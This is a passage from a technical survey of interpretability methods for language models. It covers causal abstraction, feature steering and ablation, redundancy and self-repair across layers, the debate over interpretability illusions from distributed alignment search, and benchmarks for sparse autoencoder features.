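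The theory also explains why natural values matter. In this kind of analysis, a value inside the network has a meaning only if some input produces it. The algorithm "decline if the name is unfamiliar" makes a prediction for a feature value of 15 but not for 118, which doesn't occur on any of the unedited questions. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a successful interchange analysis implies that the model can be controlled, but that the converse doesn't hold. In the extreme case, steering could control the model along a direction whose value is the same on every input, so swapping that value between inputs would never change anything.

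Causal abstraction needs a limit on how researchers match variables to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that arbitrarily complex matching can map any network to any algorithm. Most studies allow only linear matching, which assumes that models store concepts as directions or subspaces. Researchers also have to decide which edits count as evidence, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses this problem. Che and Li avoid an open-ended search by fixing each feature or direction before the final test. As a result, a low score rules out only that representation, with that edit at that location.

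### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state such conditions explicitly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim about a feature: that it is associated with a behaviour, that it can be used to control the behaviour, and that the behaviour on one particular input would have been different without it. In their terms, steering identifies a "control handle". To call the feature a variable that the model computes with, a researcher also needs evidence such as transfer to new kinds of input and edits that combine with the rest of the computation as predicted. The state-tracking experiment directly tests whether edits combine in this way.

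In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, since a word like "encodes" can be causal or descriptive.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that measuring an edit's effect doesn't by itself show why the effect occurred, which they summarize as "Validation is not identification." They want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a dedicated section on such assumptions.

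The audit is weaker evidence than that count suggests, because the coders for the 30 papers read only abstracts and basic details, where a list of assumptions would be unusual. In a smaller audit, six of ten papers partly discussed their assumptions. Lin and Liu also misdescribe some of the work they criticize. They say Huang and colleagues treated single neurons as the causal units, although that study swapped groups of neurons. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, but a required section could easily become a formality, as Lin and Liu acknowledge.

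Adding 400 times the unknown-name feature's decoder direction, from the name to the end of the prompt, raises abstention in Gemma 2 2B. This is evidence that the model uses the feature only if the large edit works through the same pathways as the feature's natural values. The result of the experiment with values of 15.5 and 117.8 counts against that assumption.

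## Features whose suppression matters only in combination

When suppressing a feature changes nothing, redundancy may be the reason. The table shows this in a toy model with two features, $a$ and $b$, which both equal 1 until a researcher sets one or both to zero.

| Output rule | Neither removed | $a$ removed | $b$ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
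| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the first rule, removing one feature changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. Under the second rule, each feature looks responsible for all of the output. The separate effects add up to the joint effect only under the third rule, as Mueller and colleagues found when they steered pairs of features.

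Suppressing features in groups would reveal redundancy, but an SAE with 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs and over 5 trillion triples, so researchers have to guess which groups to try.

### Three features in Qwen

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a group of three features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model tends to write about consciousness and the nature of reality when asked open questions, such as what fascinates it. The researchers looked for SAE features that were more active on those answers than on others, and labelled three of them "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The three directions are nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

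They steered at every token with a unit-length direction multiplied by a strength $c$, and counted a negative $c$ as suppression. They used three introspective prompts and three practical ones, which asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

At $c = -500$, suppressing a single feature left the practical answers intact. Suppressing two usually left the recipe and the tyre instructions readable, but it always broke the engine explanation. With all three suppressed, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with nonsense. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave "Vc. 100+" in place of a quantity. The engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure".

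The researchers recommend testing features on a *steering grid*, whose rows are kinds of edit (to a single feature, a joint set of features, or a random direction) and whose columns are edit strengths. The usual check of a feature's label covers one cell, an edit to a single feature at one typical strength.

### Matching the size of the edit

Three edits at once disturb the model more than one does. The sum of three directions of length one has length

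$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.11 + 0.24)} \approx 1.91,$$

so the joint edit at −500 is about as large as a single-feature edit at −956. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with the philosophy feature alone at −1000 and with 50 random directions at −1000. All three edits made the activation vector 50–58% longer and turned it by the same angle. They also tried five other sets of three features at −500, matched for size and chosen for being active on practical text.

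| Edit | Answers with placeholder text | Flagged as broken by the standard check | Vocabulary diversity (unedited = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

"Placeholder text" means invented codes such as "(CCL)" or "Vc. 100+". It appeared in 9.7% of the answers from joint suppression and 0.25% of those from random directions, and most of the random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". This kind of damage therefore depends on which directions are edited, not only on the size of the edit. But by the standard check, the random directions and the other sets of three did at least as much damage.

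The comparison with a single feature is the most direct evidence about redundancy, but it is weaker. One case in 90 against seven in 72 is a large ratio, but the 95% intervals overlap slightly. The size of the edit can also matter, as steering upwards shows. With all three features at +500, philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 practical answers. With the philosophy feature alone, they appeared in none of 45 at +500 and in 25 of 45 at +1000, which matches the joint edit in size.

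These edits also do more than suppress the features. The researchers chose features that are less active on practical text, so there is little activation to remove when the model writes a recipe. On average, the philosophy feature's activation was only about 12 higher on philosophical answers than on practical ones, but the edit lowers it by 500. In the toy model $\min(1, a+b)$, setting $a$ to 0 changes nothing, but setting it to −1 brings the output to 0, because the negative value cancels $b$. A large negative push can therefore break an answer that never depended on the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features "jointly necessary" for coherent content, but they would need to set the features to zero to show this.

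Hoang and colleagues removed sets of features in this way, on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, removing the selected set at the last token of the prompt lowered accuracy more than removing random sets did. They used 20 random sets, matched for size and for how often and how strongly their features were active. This is better evidence that a model uses a group of features, though it doesn't show that each member is dispensable.

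Some features matter on their own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features of Gemma 2 2B that respond to a single token. Removing one of these features damaged the logits more than removing other features with similar activation at the same positions. Removing those other features had almost no effect on the tokens measured.

### An effect that changes with strength

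Comparing results along a row of the grid can also give researchers a reason to change a feature's label. The researchers named the self-disclaimer feature after answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". On questions like "Are you sentient?", the unedited model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. Turning the feature down to −1000 reduced the rate to 3.1%, as expected from its label. But turning it up to +500 also reduced the rate, to 34.4%, and the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

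Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, so the change of voice is partly a result of the text breaking down. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B changed the voice with less damage to the text. At −200, every answer used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% of unedited answers, and the vocabulary was almost as varied as usual. Disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, so most answers had both the "we" and a disclaimer.

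It is unclear how common such changes are. An automatic search through 50 Qwen features flagged one more, but the output was broken text. The researchers explain that Qwen already repeats itself at the strengths that alter its style.

### Broken text that passes the checks

The standard check for broken text flags an answer if it is very short, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a long run of one character. It misses repeated phrases such as "high-pressure, and high-pressure, and high-pressure", because no word directly follows itself. With all three Qwen features at +500, the check flagged none of the practical answers, although their ratio of different words to total words was only 35% of normal.

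Another common check measures how probable the steered text is under the unedited model. This favours repetition, which is easy to predict, over a real change of style. The contemplative answers had 6.8 times the negative log-probability per token of normal text, which is far worse than the 1.3 times for the broken text from the automatic search, even though that text was mostly single words separated by commas.

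Reports that steering left a model's fluency intact are therefore less reassuring if they rest on these two checks alone.

### Gemma and Llama

The contrast with random directions also appeared in two other models. In Gemma 2 2B, turning up three features together at +200 broke 58% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of equal size and none for a single feature at +200. The researchers didn't test the single feature at 345, the strength that would match the combined size of the three-feature change. At 400 it broke 39%, so part of the joint effect may again come from size.

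For Llama 3.1 8B they did match the single feature. These are the results on practical prompts:

| Edit | Down: flagged | Down: diversity | Up: flagged | Up: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, strength 10 | 20.8% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.42 |
| One feature, strength 17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 | 0% | 0.79 |
| Random directions, strength 17.9 | 0% | 0.90 | 2.5% | 0.94 |

When the edits were equally large, turning down one feature did about as much damage as turning down three. Combining features clearly added to the effect only when they were turned up.

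All these comparisons use the same six prompts, and answers to the same prompt are not independent. Six of the seven placeholder cases in Qwen came from the recipe and the tyre instructions, which have the most rigid format. The study is a good demonstration that single-feature tests can miss effects, but the narrow set of prompts and the size of the edits make it weak evidence about what these three features do on ordinary text.

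### When later layers compensate

Redundancy can also occur across layers. In *self-repair*, a later part of the model changes what it contributes after researchers remove an earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind and prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

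They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first is the layer's *direct effect*, which is how much its output, multiplied by the model's output weights, adds to the logit of the most likely answer. The second is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. On most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also rely on the layer. In the examples they show, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the logit, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering it, lowered it less.

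Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, and on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right answer became more probable after they removed the head.

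Part of it is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The change is then

$$(1.02 - 1) \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21,$$

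although no other part of the model has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

Another part comes from neurons that were cancelling some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. In Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

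*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a clear case of compensation in GPT-2, using a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Removing the main heads that supply the name lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of a known set of backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Randomly chosen heads did not respond. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block from a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed, and found that compensation depended on the block's content.

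The effect of removing a direction can also depend on the layer, for similar reasons. In an experiment from *Steering the Language Axis*, about 89% of the characters that a small Qwen model wrote were Chinese. Removing the model's language direction in early or middle layers barely changed this share, but removing it in the last layer cut the share to 18%. Later layers may restore the information after an early removal, or other directions may already contain it.

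### Suppression as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup parts already respond to the removed signal in the normal model, disputing the view that they switch on after a removal. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually changed these neurons' values. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ is the natural value, −1 is the value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint.

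If a later component switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution should stay level and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what the component contributes at the midpoint. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so the component's support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ well. The researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest, though the two studies measured different things.

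The dose scale also shows why setting a value to zero is not a neutral edit. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, which favours neither answer, is 4. Zero corresponds to a dose of −2, twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement's value. An edit meant to remove the neuron's information therefore gives the model an exaggerated signal for "false". If the neuron's values were different, zero would correspond to a different dose, so an average over many prompts mixes edits of different strengths.

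Suppressing two parts together can distinguish a backup from a neuron that cancels some of a head's effect. In the example where the head contributes 1 and the neuron −0.7, removing both lowers the logit by 0.3, the same as removing the head alone. With a backup, removing both lowers the logit more than removing either one alone.

### Steering in both directions instead

Some researchers respond to false negatives by no longer setting features to zero. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied features that distinguish Gemma 3 4B's usual assistant voice from the characters it plays and the stories it writes. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to. They give two reasons. An SAE may split one concept among several features, so removing one leaves the others in place (absorption can also cause false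 negatives), and the model can recover the same information from another token.

They therefore steered each feature up and down by twice its highest observed value. Adding a signal works even if other features also carry it, and steering in both directions shows what the feature promotes and what it suppresses.

They acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range, so they interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect. Rushing and Nanda make the same criticism of ablation, which can also produce activations that no input would. Steering also tests only whether a feature can control the output. In $\min(1, a+b)$, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 when $b$ is 0 produces the full output, but this doesn't show how much $a$ contributes when both features are active. Che and Li's removal and rescue scores come closer to measuring that contribution.

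Danilov and colleagues also ran the same steering test on 50 random directions per layer. To pass, a direction had to have a consistent effect on at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more of six groups. In the three layers they studied, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed. A consistent effect is therefore little evidence that a feature has a function. The kind of effect was more informative, since most random directions that passed had no clear effect across groups and none brought out the assistant's voice, whereas some of the selected features did.

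Measuring a more specific outcome makes the comparison with a random control much clearer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, pushing a Qwen model along its language direction made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size.

### Predicting side effects

Steering a feature often changes more than researchers intend, so it would help to know in advance which features are safe to steer. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently the logits changed across contexts and how many features in a later layer also changed. Duan then tried to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours', which features are active alongside it, and how strongly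 it acts on the output weights.

For features left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured consistency ranged from 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.59 in Pythia 70M. The correlation for the number of other features affected ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. These predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active.

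They were less useful for choosing features. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and fewer side effects for their size. In Llama, they had about a quarter fewer side effects but were no more consistent. In Pythia, they were more consistent but had no clear reduction in side effects. The best single predictor also differed between models, so anyone using the method on a new model would first have to steer a sample of its features.

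*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts changes in whole behaviours. How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself, but its relation to the one being steered determines whether it becomes stronger or weaker. Duan made only small edits to one feature at a time, so the results don't show whether the same properties could predict a case like the Qwen recipes, where damage appeared only when three features were steered together.

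## Swapping names in a sentence: edits that work through an unused pathway

Swapping a direction's value between two ordinary inputs avoids the extreme values that steering often uses, but it can still mislead. The clearest demonstration uses a task whose mechanism researchers already partly knew. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction in one of its layers that seems to carry the order of the names. Swapping values along that direction shifts the model's preference towards "John", but swapping the whole layer's values does not.

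### How GPT-2 chooses the name

Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the mechanism in 2022. Some attention heads detect the repeated name. At the last token, four heads in layers 7 and 8 then write a signal into the residual stream that amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". Later heads, the *name movers*, read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between those four heads and the name movers, but Wang's group found no significant contribution from it.

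Since the signal has only two values, a single direction could carry it. Makelov and colleagues searched for one with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a unit vector $v$ along which a swap has the intended effect on the answer. If $h$ is the activation on one prompt and $h'$ the activation on the other, the swap is

$$h \leftarrow h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\, v .$$

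The two prompts differ only in whether they begin with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". If $v$ carries the signal, the swap should make the model ignore the wrong name and answer "John".

### A network with three hidden units

A very small network shows what can go wrong. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplies them by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so its output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is *disconnected* because its output weight is zero, although it varies with the input. The second is *dormant* because it is zero on every input, although it would affect the output if it were nonzero.

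Now run the network on 1 and copy in various parts of its activation on 5.

| Copied from the run on 5 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The fifth row works for any pair of inputs. The components along the direction are $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $x'/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $(x'-x)/2$ to each of the first two units. The output becomes

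$$2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x' .$$

This direction does as well as the third unit on an interchange test. But the swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes half of it into the dormant one, which no input ever does. The copied value is natural, but it produces an unnatural activation, as in Grant and colleagues' example of the disc. The fourth row shows the problem, because copying *more* of the natural activation, both units in full, has no effect.

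MLP layers allow many such combinations. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space, don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues also show that, if the dormant part is exactly constant, the effect is strongest when the two parts have equal length.

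### The same effect in GPT-2

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the hidden units of layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates that the search had not used. On ordinary prompts, the right name's logit is about 3.3 higher than the wrong name's. The table gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced this lead. Above 100%, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

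| What is swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

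The MLP direction behaves like the direction in the fifth row of the toy example. It loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the entire layer slightly increases the lead. Its two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that theory predicts. A search for 100 directions at once gave a similar result. Swapping all of them reduced the lead by 62%, but the reduction fell to 17% when the researchers separated each direction into its two parts and swapped both in full.

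The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect. "Connected" has a looser meaning here, because every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component, so the researchers used the 192 dimensions that three name movers read. Other evidence supports this direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Only the attention heads already known to send the signal write different values to it depending on the order of the names.

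Makelov and colleagues made a copy of the MLP with random weights, ran DAS on its hidden units, and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. The direction they found reduced the lead even more than the original one. A layer that has learned nothing can't store the order of the names, so the search's success depends on the layer's position in the model rather than on what it has learned.

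They therefore expect the same effect in any MLP layer that lies between two parts of a model when one passes a signal to the other through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal as input, and enough of the signal survives the nonlinearity for some disconnected direction to vary with it. The layer's output weights can produce almost any vector in the residual stream, so some other direction can imitate the signal.

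### Editing facts

The result was stronger for factual recall. In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they searched an MLP layer for a direction along which a swap would make the model give one fact's answer for the other, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They found directions that worked, but the effect disappeared when they swapped only the connected part of each direction. Swapping the whole layer also did almost nothing.

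This may explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a matrix $ab^\top$ to an MLP layer's output weights. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that these edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. The added matrix changes the layer's output by $(b^\top h)\,a$. An edit along a direction $v$ also adds a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on $v^\top h$. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME by editing along one direction, and the approximation stopped working once they removed the disconnected part. ROME may still be a good way to edit a fact, since an edit is allowed to create a new pathway, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

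The paper recommends several checks for a direction found by optimization:

- Swap only the connected part and see whether the effect survives.
- Compare how much the two parts vary on ordinary inputs, to see whether the connected one is nearly dormant.
- Swap the whole component.
- Search in a bottleneck such as the residual stream, which earlier layers can't bypass at that token.
- Find out which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it.

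### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations will usually vary along some directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. On their view, the effects are facts about how networks distribute information, and a method should be able to find them.

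They support this by applying the first check to the toy network's third unit, which both sides regard as a real pathway. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along this vector moves the output from 1 only to 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore seems to reject a direction it should accept. But the output is 1.8 only if the vector is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which gives an output of 5. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong in this example.) The rescaled check doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the misleading direction also passes it. The network has a single output, so after rescaling, every direction with a connected part has the same one, $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The check can therefore distinguish directions in GPT-2 but not in the toy network meant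 to explain it.

The toy network is also ambiguous in a way that both papers acknowledge. Suppose we rotate the axes so that the hidden units are

$$\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \frac{(-1,1,-2)}{\sqrt 6}, \qquad \frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt 3} .$$

The first now has the value $x/\sqrt2$ and the output weight $\sqrt2$, so it carries the whole signal. The second has an output weight of zero, and the third is zero on every input. The "illusory" direction has become the real pathway, yet the network computes the same function as before. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 a rotation like this would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, and that research on such models has found that different components have different functions.

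In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. They count a direction that changes 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, because their own studies often reach around 85%. They also point out that the right name's lead can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about percentages, but GPT-2's average lead is large, and a 47% reduction is roughly 1.5 logits. This is a large effect for one component, since several normally contribute to the signal.

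Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce the other answer in that pair, and would probably not work for other facts. These directions are therefore poor examples of what DAS finds when used carefully. The objection doesn't show that they explain where a fact is stored, and neither side claims that they do.

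The measurements are largely undisputed. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the published version of the original paper, which kept the word "illusion". The remaining dispute is about how to describe the MLP. One description is that it plays no part in the task. Another is that it contains two directions that both carry the order of the names, and their effects cancel unless an edit changes only one of them.

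Makelov and colleagues concede that the second description is possible but find it unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer along the way. The random-weights experiment, which the reply doesn't discuss, also counts against it. The first description seems better for labelling a feature. On ordinary prompts, the layer's total contribution barely depends on the order of the names, so calling the MLP direction "order of the names" could mislead readers into thinking that GPT-2 uses it to choose a name.

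### A yardstick for SAE features

Knowing the mechanism also makes it possible to grade an SAE. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a dictionary by hand for this task and used it as a standard of comparison. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for a value of an attribute is the average activation on prompts with that value minus the average on all prompts. For "Mary" as the right answer, for example,

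$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[h] .$$

Adding the three vectors for a prompt to the overall average $\bar h$ gives an approximation $\hat h$, just as an SAE's active features do. How good the approximation is depends on the choice of attributes. A dictionary based on the first, second and third names in the sentence approximated the model poorly, even though those attributes seem just as natural.

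The first test concerns approximation. Let $L(\cdot)$ be the right name's average lead when the researchers replace the activations in a group of attention heads with the vector in brackets. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(\hat h)}{L(h)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|L(\bar h + h - \hat h) - L(\bar h)\big|}{\big|L(h) - L(\bar h)\big|} .$$

Sufficiency measures whether the model can do the task with the approximation alone. Necessity measures whether it fails when it has only the average and whatever the approximation left out. Suppose the lead is normally 3.3, falls to 0.3 with the average alone, and is 0.6 when the left-out part is added back. Necessity is then $1 - 0.3/3.0 = 0.9$. The handmade dictionary and ordinary SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both measures, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

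The second test concerns control. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, one subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Mike}}$. An SAE may have no single feature for "Mary", so an algorithm chooses at most two features in total to remove or add. It tries to match the activation that the prompt with Mike would produce. This objective does little to favor edits that use a dormant pathway, whereas the DAS objective favors any edit that changes the answer. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same word as it does with the real activation from the Mike prompt.

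An SAE with about 100,000 features could allow perfectly accurate edits without separating the attributes. It could have one feature for every combination of two names and an order, so any edit would only need to swap one feature for another. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Ordinary SAEs did markedly worse than the handmade dictionary. Two newer designs were competitive with it, especially one that kept only the three largest features, matching the three attributes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had concluded in the first version of the study that SAEs fell short, and the later result came from using newer designs and choosing the SAE more carefully. A poor score on such a test may therefore reflect one way of training SAEs rather than SAEs in general.

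### Do the labels pick out the right features?

The third test checks whether a feature's label agrees with its effect. The researchers considered attribute values and combinations of them as labels, and gave each feature the one with the highest F1. Many features scored above 0.8, which guarantees that specificity and sensitivity are both at least 0.67. The researchers then repeated the edits, but chose the features that best matched the names or order being changed instead of letting the algorithm choose freely. The edits still worked to some extent, but the SAEs did worse relative to the handmade dictionary than before. Some of the features most useful for an edit evidently did not have the best-fitting labels.

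The handmade dictionary also showed what the SAEs had missed. One name mover's activations contain both names, and removing either one changes the lead by about 0.5. Yet in the best case, SAEs had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the names in the answer role but only 10% in the repeated role. The vectors for the answer are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, SAEs found more features for the repeated name. An SAE can lack a feature for something that the model represents and uses, just because something else in the same activation is a little larger.

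The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear theme. These features were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so they are not just noise. In an artificial test with two clusters of points, an SAE with many features could get a lower training loss than one with a single correct feature per cluster, so, as with absorption, a lower loss doesn't mean better labels.

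All of this depends on knowing the relevant attributes beforehand, and on prompts that follow a template. Two smaller experiments suggest that the results partly carry over. For sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17", swapping two features of an SAE trained on the task gave the same prediction as the real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The other experiment used prompts about a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport. Its small model and SAEs were trained on children's stories, not on the task. Changing up to eight features did not match the effect of the handmade vectors.

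## Random dictionaries that pass the standard tests

Researchers could grade SAE features on the name task because they already knew how the model does that task. For most features they have no known answer to check against, so they rely on average scores for a whole SAE, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations or how well its labels predict which texts activate its features. These scores are evidence of real features only if an SAE without real features would score lower. Several studies have tested this by randomizing part of the SAE or the whole model it describes, and some scores fell surprisingly little.

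### Putting a number on monosemanticity

Researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity, as Filus and Pokuciński (2026) point out in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. Two recent scores use texts already labeled by concept.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, introduced the *Feature Monosemanticity Score*. They train a decision tree, which splits texts by the value of one feature at a time, to separate texts with a concept from texts without it. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the best single feature, $a_1$ the accuracy of the best feature that remains after removing that one, and $c_i$ the accuracy with $i$ features. Then

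$$\text{local} = 2(a_0 - a_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0), \qquad \text{score} = a_0 \cdot \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2} .$$

The local part of the score is high if no other feature could replace the best one, and the global part is high if adding features doesn't help. An SAE of Llama 3 8B scored 0.27 on average. Härle and colleagues trained a version with the concept labels, reserving one feature for each concept, and it scored 0.52. The ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of that version's best single feature.

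The score is hard to interpret. An SAE with no information about a concept would have an $a_0$ of 0.5, a local part of 0 and a global part of 1, which gives a score of 0.25. The ordinary SAE scored almost the same, although its best features had an average accuracy of 0.70. Another limitation is that the score tests whether a concept has a single feature, but not whether that feature also responds to other concepts. If a feature for toxic language were also active on chess games, the score would be no lower on a dataset without chess.

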